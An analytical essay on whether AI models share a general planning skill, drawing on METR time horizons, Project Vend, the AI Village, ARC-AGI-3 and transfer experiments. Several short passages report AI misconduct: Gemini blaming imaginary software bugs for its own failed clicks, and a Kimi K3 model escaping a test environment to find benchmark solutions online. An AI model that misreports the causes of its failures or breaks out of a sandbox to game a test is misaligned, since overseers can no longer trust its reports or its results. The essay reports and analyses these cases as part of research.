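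A 27-hour horizon doesn't make a model reliable for 27 hours. If the slope is still 0.6, which may not hold for the new tasks, the curve gives these figures:

| Chance of success | Human time for the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is a long extrapolation. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But the table shows how a model that can finish three days of work might still fail one in ten two-hour tasks.

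METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. So an accumulation of small random slips can't be the main reason GPT-5 failed. Its abilities were uneven even within software work. Many of the tasks needed some knowledge or ability that it lacked, even though they took people about as long as the tasks it always completed.

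Time horizons are also weaker evidence about persistence than they sound. They measure how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents take fewer actions, partly because they can often write in one go a program that a person would build in stages. A task that takes a person three days might therefore require far fewer decisions from a model, so the 27-hour figure doesn't directly test Ngo's prediction about an agent that runs for weeks.

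The tasks do need some persistence. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This is close to what Gillen meant by robust planning. A model that can complete such a task has some ability to revise a plan, at least in software, where the computer reports most errors immediately.

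The exact number of hours is uncertain. As of a January update, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. If METR's testers are faster or slower than typical experts by as much as they differ from one another, the horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

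Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so it probably reflects a real gain in ability.

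### Horizons in other domains

All of this concerns software and AI research. On the uniform-skill view, horizons should be similar in other fields, but METR found in 2025 that they differed widely. It fitted the same kind of curve to published scores from nine existing tests for which it could estimate human times, and ran no new experiments.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
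| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rate, about two years behind |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Tesla's software isn't a language model, so its slow progress isn't evidence for or against a shared skill in systems like Claude. Computer use is the important comparison because many of the same models did both kinds of task.

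Poor perception explains some of that gap. OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, gives the model screenshots, and its developers traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Suppose a model passes 40 percent of such tasks. If accurate clicking turned three-quarters of its failures into successes, it would pass 85 percent. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, that increase corresponds to a horizon about 12 times as long. This would explain a large part of a 40-fold to 100-fold gap, but not all of it. The estimate is also probably too high, because a model that clicks accurately may still make other mistakes.

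The second test, WebArena, can give the model the underlying structure of a web page as text. Models had short horizons there too, and METR acknowledges that inaccurate clicking alone might not explain this. The models may have lacked experience with websites or been worse at pursuing a goal through one, but we can't tell which from these scores.

The rate of growth is some evidence for a shared skill. If a horizon depends on general steering skill multiplied by the quality of the inputs in a domain, then improving that skill should lengthen every horizon by the same proportion. Horizons for software and computer use grew at similar rates. But developers were working on both at once, so two separate skills could have improved together. METR also had little data on domains with short horizons, and it had to assume a slope for OSWorld because it had only overall scores.

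In some domains, length hardly matters. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about an hour of video doesn't take many more steps to answer than one about two minutes. Long tasks are probably hard for models because many steps depend on earlier ones, and a longer input doesn't necessarily add such steps.

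METR hasn't published a newer comparison this broad, but in 2026 it still expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### From test tasks to real work

Models also do much worse on real work than on METR's tasks, even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where they remain uneven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46 percent of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated that would take a person two to four hours. On the curve above, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 87 percent of three-hour tasks.

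Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The horizons Naam estimates from METR's data and an index of general model ability are 33 times longer than the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than that inside Google. These ratios depend on an extrapolation and may be too high. But if they are even roughly right, the gap between test tasks and real tasks in one field is about as wide as the gap METR found between programming and clicking through a website.

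Part of this comes from how METR times people. It uses testers who are skilled but new to the problem, and compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. OpenAI's researchers already know their own code and their colleagues' plans, so a job that takes them three hours might take a newcomer much longer. An agent that starts without this background is closer to the newcomer. On the shared-skill view, this background is a missing input, and agents should improve a lot when given it.

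Background knowledge may not be enough, though. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard it sets for employees.

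In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is a steering problem because the designer has to find something that colleagues will want to use. That also requires knowing what those colleagues already have and what they consider a waste of time. A person who knew this would normally show them a rough draft first. A model that could do this and didn't would be steering badly, while a model that had to submit its design without feedback would mostly be guessing. In the same update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but that task tests judgment and involves no outcome to bring about.

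### A fridge and a web store

Scores like these show that a model failed but not how. Two public experiments with earlier models followed the failures as they happened.

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, consisting of a fridge with a checkout on top. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and discussed orders with employees. Toner finds it remarkable that this worked at all, but describes some odd behaviour. When someone offered $100 for a set of drinks that cost $15, Claude said it would consider the idea but showed little interest. It sometimes made up the address for electronic payments, so it couldn't receive the money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it began stocking metal objects without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It also told an employee that it would be waiting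 by the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic's account of the project also describes Claude giving discounts to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one employee questioned this, Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

The AI Village is a website on which several models, each with its own computer, pursue a new goal every season. One season they competed to sell merchandise. In Toner's telling, Gemini lost and wrote a blog post about bugs that had supposedly held it back, such as an unresponsive "publish" button. According to an editor's note, all but one of these bugs were imaginary. Gemini had been clicking in the wrong place without noticing.

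The causes of these failures fall under four headings, although some of the choices are debatable:

| What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Gemini missed the buttons on its web store | Poor perception |
| Gemini blamed the software and carried on | Failure to revise a plan |
| Claude invented a payment address | Lost memory |
| Claude claimed to be waiting in a blazer | Lost memory, of its own situation |
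| Claude sold metal cubes at a loss | Bad judgment of people |
| Claude didn't pursue the $100 offer | Failure to revise a plan |
| Claude brought back the discounts | Lost memory or failure to revise a plan |

Only a failure to revise a plan is plainly a failure of steering. Gemini's bad aim was more like a problem with perception, and a better view of the screen might have fixed it. Its decision to blame the website is harder to excuse, because when it kept clicking and nothing happened, it should have suspected its own clicks too. It could have tested this by clicking on something else or checking where the pointer was. One of the bugs was real, so blaming the software wasn't absurd, but Gemini blamed it for everything that went wrong.

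The metal cubes are a borderline case. A more worldly shopkeeper might have realised that the employees were partly amusing themselves. But Claude also lacked a fact it could have looked up, and failing to get information that is easily available counts against a model's steering.

It is hard to tell why Claude went back to offering discounts. It may have understood the objection and then returned to an old habit of pleasing customers, which would be a failure to revise its plan. Or the conversation in which it decided to stop may have dropped out of its memory. Showing Claude a note about the decision every morning would have separated the two explanations. If the discounts had then stopped, we would know that memory was the problem.

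Anthropic did something along these lines in a second phase, which it described in December 2025. Newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and the business mostly stopped losing money. But Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures, such as requiring Claude to check prices and delivery times before quoting for an order. A cost record only gives the model information, whereas a rule about when to check it does some of the steering for the model, as the added steps may have done in the card game Hanabi. The same improvement from better records alone would have been stronger evidence for the shared-skill view. Employees could still talk Claude into bad ideas. For example, it was prepared to agree on a future price for onions until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

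These models are all old, and nobody has shown that the latest ones would make the same mistakes. In November 2026, Andon Labs gave 15 businesses to three leading models. The losses suggest that running a company is still difficult for them, but the published results don't include a similar breakdown of causes.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a model can revise its ideas, because its games come without stated rules or goals. A player sees a grid, makes a move, sees what changes and has to infer how the game works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize says the benchmark tests exploring, building a model of the game, choosing a goal and planning. People can solve all the games.

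The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so wasted moves lower the score. OpenAI estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. The AI scores below come from different sets of games, so small differences mean little.

| Player | Games | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Leaderboard | Standard | 0.4% |
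| GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaderboard | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Earlier reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| Average human tester | Public | Their own | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Earlier reasoning kept | 99.9% |

When GPT-5.6 Sol first played, the software deleted its private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When the software instead kept the reasoning and condensed long histories, the model scored higher, wrote only a sixth as much, and stuck to coherent strategies for longer.

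OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The original software therefore put GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions it had never trained for, and it lost track of the task, much as Ngo's agent does. It showed the skill once it had its earlier reasoning back. The same model had already finished Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone, using software that suited it, and had beaten a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended.

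Memory explained only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall, because it still scored below the average person when its reasoning was restored. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra closed that gap, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down how each game worked as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the board and plan moves. A player who relied on recipes for familiar games would have no reason to do this. It is much closer to the general method Gillen predicted, in which one notices what one doesn't know and sets out to learn it.

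The results for different amounts of reasoning also show how much memory matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.4 percent on a medium reasoning setting when its earlier reasoning was kept. When that reasoning was dropped, it scored 38.6 percent on the medium setting and 62.7 percent on the highest. Extra reasoning seems to have made up for only part of the loss of earlier reasoning.

The standard software carries forward any notes the model decides to keep, so a missing input may not explain the whole 37-point difference. GPT-6 Astra's notes evidently weren't good enough to replace its full reasoning, and choosing what to note is arguably part of steering. ARC Prize could test how much of the difference comes from poor choices, and how much from the limits of any short note, by giving one model another's notes.

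The same difficulty comes up in ordinary programming. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admits that each time the software condenses a long session, it can drop details about why a repair failed. An agent needs those details to avoid trying the same repair again, so memory loss can look like inflexibility. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6 Astra can now keep separate notes that the software doesn't repeatedly condense.

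*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent by December 2026 with its reasoning kept, and that the team Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using a system that anyone can run offline. The second result weakens the first as evidence for a skill that works everywhere. If a system built for these games in particular can do fairly well, then doing well at them doesn't require the ability to run a shop or prove theorems. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, so its performance is better evidence of such a skill.

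ARC Prize is careful about what the games measure. They are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite end. Running a shop is less predictable because customers change their minds, and there is no definite point at which the owner has won. The games do show that a leading model can work out unfamiliar rules and adapt its plan to them, so these models can do more than follow memorised plans.

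### Do errors become more random?

Ngo's agent fails by losing its way, not by heading steadily for the wrong place. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these is more common. They had models attempt the same task repeatedly and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the part that recurs on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

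average squared error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". Suppose the right price for a drink is $3. One model always charges $2, and another charges $2 half the time and $4 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 1, but the first model's incoherence is 0 and the second's is 1. The first seems to be aiming at the wrong price, and the second at no particular price.

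Hägele and colleagues found that models became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting, on every task and model the researchers tested. Increasing model size didn't reliably reduce incoherence, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent. The group expects the failures of capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

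This is roughly what Ngo predicted, and it is some evidence against the models' ability to steer. A system that steers well corrects its random errors, as a driver corrects for gusts of wind, so they shouldn't add up over a long task. But models also think longer about harder problems, so the difficulty may be causing both the long reasoning and the scattered answers. Incoherence is also only the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if a larger model cuts bias from 6 to 0.5 and variance from 4 to 1.5, its incoherence rises from 40 to 75 percent.

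The distinction matters in practice because random errors are easier to remove. Someone can ask a model for the same calculation ten times and take the most common answer. This works for arithmetic and for proofs that a computer can check. It helps a shopkeeper much less, because each tungsten cube can be sold only once.

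## Does steering skill carry over to tasks that were not trained?

If models have one steering skill that serves many domains, practice in one domain should make them better in others, which researchers call transfer. Several groups have run small experiments of the kind that could test Ngo's position against Yudkowsky's. Many scores went up, but it is hard to tell whether the models had learned to steer or only to present their answers properly.

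### The argument from practice

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models get good at whatever they get to practise, rather than building up a single general ability. If so, a model's uneven abilities mostly reflect what was in its training data.

Reed's evidence is how developers now improve their models. Companies such as Mechanize build training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check. Reed says that at Mechanize, one engineer spends a week on each environment, and each environment fixes one observed failure in a leading model. Models used to gain many abilities at once whenever developers made them bigger, but now developers have to work on each ability separately.

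Reed also explains that programming is so far ahead because a model's training data contain actual programs, whereas for most jobs they contain only descriptions, commentary and advice. Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the tabletop game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

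Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a similar argument from the cost of training models task by task. Developers pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that most of this would be pointless if models were close to learning as people do. He describes a dinner where a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job, and the parts differ between laboratories and from day to day.

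Sutskever's remark that models generalise poorly compared with people fits both essays. But a model could generalise far worse than people and still carry a good deal of skill from one domain to another.

The spending is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel grants that it may be cheaper to teach a common tool once, during training, than to have every copy of a model learn it on the job. Employers also send staff on Excel courses, and this doesn't show that the staff lack general intelligence. The important question is whether a model that has practised in one environment also improves at tasks nobody built an environment for, and we can't answer it from Mechanize's working methods. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he suggests, but he would have expected AI companies to show this by now.

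Part of Reed's argument is about information rather than skill. Nobody knows what customers will buy until someone offers it to them, so no simulation can contain the answer. Reed spends weeks preparing for games of Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about 12 hours, and within five minutes the plans are worthless because the other players don't do what Reed expected. This would happen to any player, however skilled. The shared-skill view predicts only that a good steerer will find out what information it lacks and adapt, as Gillen argued about research.

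### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first examined more than 20 existing models trained to reason. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved correspondingly at other things. But these models differed in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had gone through pretraining but had not yet learned to behave like a chatbot.

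Three copies of this model trained on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model. The solutions included long written reasoning for one copy but not for the other. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Before training | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
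|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

The large rise in planning scores is almost certainly not evidence of a shared skill. The copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning hardly improved at mathematics, yet it got the highest planning score, so better mathematical reasoning can't be the cause. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so random guesses should score well above the original model's 10.7 percent. That model probably gave its answers in a form that the grading program couldn't read, which any of the three kinds of training would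 have fixed.

The planning test also distorts the researchers' summary measure, the transferability index. They take the average relative improvement on the other reasoning tests, divide it by the average relative improvement in mathematics, and multiply by 100. The reinforcement learning copy has an index of about 80, which falls to about 15 without the planning test. The copy that barely improved at mathematics has an index of 741.5, because its planning gain is divided by that very small improvement.

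The programming result is much better evidence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the programming score by 11 points, while both kinds of imitation lowered it. All three copies had practised giving complete answers, and one of the imitators had also learned to reason at length. If format or length were enough, that copy should have improved too. So the copy trained by reinforcement learning seems to have learned something from mathematics that is useful for programming, though its gain was much smaller than the 26 points it gained in mathematics.

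Huan and colleagues also looked for words that training had made more or less likely. In the imitator's answer to a request for a resignation email, these included "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which usually mark where a model checks its work or goes back to try something else. Writing such an email involves nothing to backtrack from. The imitators had also become much worse at following instructions. A model can therefore pick up the wording of careful reasoning without its benefits, and anyone who measures steering by counting such words will overestimate it.

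Reinforcement learning changed far fewer words than training by imitation did. In the answer to a short algebra puzzle, it changed 15 words, compared with 390 for imitation. This may be why it did so little damage to performance on other tasks. It also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to make better use of abilities it already had.

### Six domains and a one-way pattern

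Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer among six domains. They collected problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, in which a model predicts what a program will do without running it. They then used reinforcement learning to train models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain, and tested each model on all six.

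Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose almost regardless of which domain the model had practised, while scores in logic, simulation and table tasks rose mainly when the model had practised that same domain. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already given the models a lot of mathematics, programming and science, so nearly any further training would bring it out.

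Earlier results support this explanation. Other researchers had raised the mathematics scores of Qwen models, the family used here, by giving rewards at random or even for wrong answers. A model can't learn algebra from random rewards, so the ability must have been there already. An improvement in mathematics after training on something else is therefore weak evidence that a skill has carried over. An improvement in logic puzzles would be better evidence, but Cheng and colleagues found little improvement there.

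This counts against the shared-skill view, at least for models of this size. Logic puzzles need no outside knowledge, and solving one means searching for an arrangement that satisfies every clue. If mathematics practice had improved a general skill at search, it should have improved performance on the puzzles too.

The most dramatic scores need some caution, however, because answer format can hide transfer or be mistaken for it. In a Zebra puzzle, the solver fills in a grid using clues, such as who lives next to whom. Models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics scored about 1 percent. Cheng and colleagues' models, which had trained on all six domains, scored 39 percent at the smaller size and 45 percent at the larger. But the grading gave partial credit, so even random answers in a complete grid should have scored more than 1 percent. The mathematics models may have failed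 to produce a readable grid, in which case the gap is weak evidence about their logic.

The single-domain experiments are more trustworthy. Cheng and colleagues continued each training run until the scores levelled off, and used the same general instructions throughout, so that they wouldn't mistake a model's early progress in following instructions for better reasoning. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a model can learn the answer format of one domain and still make mistakes with another's.

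Models that practised logic wrote shorter answers as they improved, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gains in logic either. Answers also got shorter for models that practised programming or tables, but longer for those that practised mathematics or science.

To see whether the training had taught anything new, the researchers gave a model many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On a mathematics contest, the trained 7-billion-parameter model did better than the original when both had only a few attempts, but the original caught up at 64 attempts. Training had mostly helped the model find solutions it could already reach in fewer attempts. On the Zebra puzzles, the trained models solved problems that the originals didn't solve even with many attempts, so practice on logic, unlike practice elsewhere, had apparently taught them something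 new.

When Cheng and colleagues trained one model on all six sets, it did about as well in each domain as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. So training on the other domains didn't hurt its performance. But the combined model had practised on 18,000 problems instead of 3,000. If the other 15,000 had exercised the same skill, we would expect it to do clearly better than the single-domain models.

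In a separate experiment, the researchers compared training on ordinary mathematics problems with training on mainly hard ones. Training on the hard problems raised a contest score from 15.8 to 21.7 percent but lowered the score on fairly easy programming problems from 82.3 to 73.1 percent.

### From poker to algebra

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on games with hardly any subject matter. The models played tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker (poker with only three cards) against copies of themselves. They were rewarded only at the end of a game, for winning. Playing to win these games is steering in the same plain sense as Stockfish's chess.

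The researchers then gave the models six mathematics tests and two tests of science and general academic questions, none of which was used in training. The table shows average scores in percent across all eight tests.

| Model | Earlier training | Before games | After games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Base model | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Base model | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | Base model | 25.8 | 33.8 |
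| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Already follows instructions | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Already trained to reason | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Training on tic-tac-toe and poker can raise a base model's mathematics score by ten points, but models that had already received further training gained only one or two. If the games taught a kind of strategic thinking that other training doesn't, those models should have gained more. The simplest explanation is that much of the base models' improvement came from skills any such training would teach, like finishing an answer and putting it where the grader checks.

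Another result in the paper supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues tested their models on Pig Dice, a game in which a player keeps rolling a die to collect points but loses them on a bad roll. The base model won 0.2 percent of its games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. After training on any one of the three other games, it won about 98 percent. The instruction-following version of the model won 97.6 percent without any game training. The base model had probably been making invalid moves or some equally glaring mistake, which almost any training would fix.

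Not all of the gain seems to come from this. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model taught it the same formats, but raised its average only to 39.7. Octothinker isn't a Qwen model, so the unusual ease with which Qwen models improve at mathematics can't explain its eight-point gain.

To find out what had carried over, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, look for three habits in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to math problems. By late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the solutions. Calculating the average payoff of a choice appeared in 78 percent of the games but only 28 percent of the solutions, which makes sense because few of the problems involve chance.

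Breaking a problem into cases is a way of setting subgoals, so this is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a part of steering moved from one domain to another. But the models' pretraining data also included many mathematics problems that people had solved by cases. To show that the habit made the solutions correct, researchers would have to suppress it in a trained model and see whether the model's mathematics score fell back.

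The choice of opponent also affected how much the training carried over. A model that always played against the same version of Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its mathematics improved less than that of a model playing against itself. A model can beat a fixed opponent by learning to exploit its weaknesses, but those tricks stop working if the opponent keeps improving. This suggests a way to partly reconcile these results with Reed. Practice on one fixed task may well teach a narrow habit, while practice that keeps changing may teach something more useful on other tasks.

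When Liu and colleagues set models that specialised in different games against one another, skill carried over mostly to similar games. The poker specialist won 91.7 percent of its Pig Dice games, and the tic-tac-toe specialist did best at Snake, another game played on a grid. This is more transfer than we would expect if each game needed a separate skill, but less than a single general skill would produce. The models seem instead to have a few skills that each apply to several games, such as weighing odds or picturing a board.

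*REASONING GYM* (2025) reports gains that appear broader, but they are in mathematics, the field in which scores rise most easily after training on something else. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as following a procedure step by step, raised algebra scores by 29.1 percent and geometry scores by 22.3 percent, although the models saw no algebra or geometry problems during that training.

### Larger models and longer tasks

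A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that reinforcement learning might be at an early stage. Pretraining gave models common sense about the world only when it covered an enormous variety of text. Training in enough varied environments might do the same for agency, producing models that can work things out as they go in a new situation, keeping notes for themselves. Three games or six sets of problems are far too few to test this idea, and the models in these experiments were small. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as the model Huan and colleagues trained.

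The research from 2026 doesn't yet fill this gap. *When Domains Interact* (2026) again trains a 4-billion-parameter model, this time on pairs of domains that include science, logic and puzzles. It reports that transfer from one domain to another needn't match transfer in the reverse direction, and that the order of training matters. The first finding agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results. The second counts somewhat against a simple version of the shared-skill view, on which practice in any order should build up the same skill. But later training can damage what a model learned earlier, so order could matter even if the skill is shared.

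*Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports transfer from pictures to text in a large model. Moonshot trained this earlier model by reinforcement learning on visual tasks, and its scores also rose on two text-only tests of academic questions. Before that stage, the developers had tried adding human-designed examples of visual problem-solving and found that these made the model generalise worse. Huan and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning helped on untrained tasks and imitation did harm, so the difference between the two methods doesn't seem to be limited to small models, though answering academic questions requires little steering.

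Tests of agents come closer to answering this question because they can show checking and backtracking that a final score doesn't reveal. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular describes how K3 behaved in long hacking exercises. K3 kept track of how far an attack had progressed, recovered when an approach failed, and turned partial findings into confirmed results more consistently than an earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2. It might have learned to do this by practising attacks, or by debugging ordinary programs and applying the same skill to attacks, and Irregular's tests can't distinguish between the two. To find out, a developer would have to train a model without the attacks and then test it on them.

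### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

Moonshot did roughly that with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, though for safety rather than to study transfer. Anyone can download and run the model, and the company didn't want to make hacking easier. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, but kept the model's general programming skills.

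*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with hacking material solved 90.5 percent, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81 percent.

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. If models needed a separate training environment to fix each failure, a model with no hacking practice in its new training should have stayed much closer to 33 percent.

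The improvement fits the shared-skill view fairly well. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, in which Moonshot used much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports especially large gains on work that takes repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. Breaking into a program requires all four. On this reading, K3 already had a lot of knowledge about hacking, and K3.1 Pro became better at using it.

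There are several other explanations, and more than one may be true:

- **Knowledge left in the base.** K3 went through pretraining before Moonshot made K3.1 Pro. Unless the company repeated that stage, which would be very expensive, whatever K3 had read about hacking is still in the new model.
- **Closely related practice.** Someone who repairs a program has to find the flaw first, and finding the flaw is a large part of exploiting it. General programming practice may therefore be hacking practice under another name.
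- **An incomplete filter.** Discussions of security turn up in programming manuals, bug reports and the comments inside programs, and a filter that caught all of them would remove much of what a programmer needs to know.
- **An unusually weak starting point.** British and American government testers found that K3 was well behind the leading US models at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The article suggests that K3 may have learned partly from the output of other models, which might have left a gap in this area. Some of the later improvement could then be K3.1 Pro catching up with its own general level. Refusals are a less likely cause of the low score, since K3 helped the testers with attacks without objecting.
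- **Leaked answers.** The flaws in the test are real, so descriptions of some of them may have been in the training data.

The last possibility is a growing problem for every study of transfer, because a model that has seen the test will appear to have carried a skill over to it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a scientific calculation in which K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction, then rejected it because it took its instructions to forbid it. The task contained no such instruction, yet the answer passed the hidden check. The model may have seen a version of the task that did. This was a different test from Moonshot's, so it doesn't show that the hacking score is wrong. According to Constantin, K3 also escaped from a test environment in August to find a benchmark's solutions online. That takes some skill at steering, but it makes the test result unreliable.

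Related practice seems the most important of these explanations. Reed could reply that K3.1 Pro did practise hacking, because hacking is mostly programming. That may be right, but then practice in one kind of work can raise performance in another from 33 to 81 percent, and a week's work on one environment might improve much more than the failure it was built to fix. But as with the red and blue cars, the closer hacking is to programming, the less we can learn from the result about a skill that would also help in running a shop.

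Moonshot's two versions also differ in two ways, because the company removed both the reading material and the practice from one of them. A more informative experiment would train four versions: one with both, one with neither, one with only the reading and one with only the practice. On the shared-skill view, the version that had only read about hacking should do nearly as well as the version with both, since it would have the knowledge and could use steering skill learned from other tasks. On the separate-skills view, it should do much worse, because it would never have practiced hacking. Repeating the experiment without ordinary programming practice would show how well the skill carries over from tasks less similar to hacking.

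## Do models contain one planning mechanism or many?

Even a perfect transfer experiment would not settle whether a model has one planning mechanism or many. If practice at programming made a model better at hacking, it might use one planning mechanism for both, or two that rely on the same facts about software. A lack of transfer is just as ambiguous. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), a language model with extra training on planning puzzles gave valid plans for 82.9 percent of problems of the kinds it had practised and for none of the other kinds. It may have learned a separate recipe for each kind of puzzle. But its score also fell sharply when the researchers changed only the names or the layout of the problems, so it may instead have failed to parse the unfamiliar puzzles.

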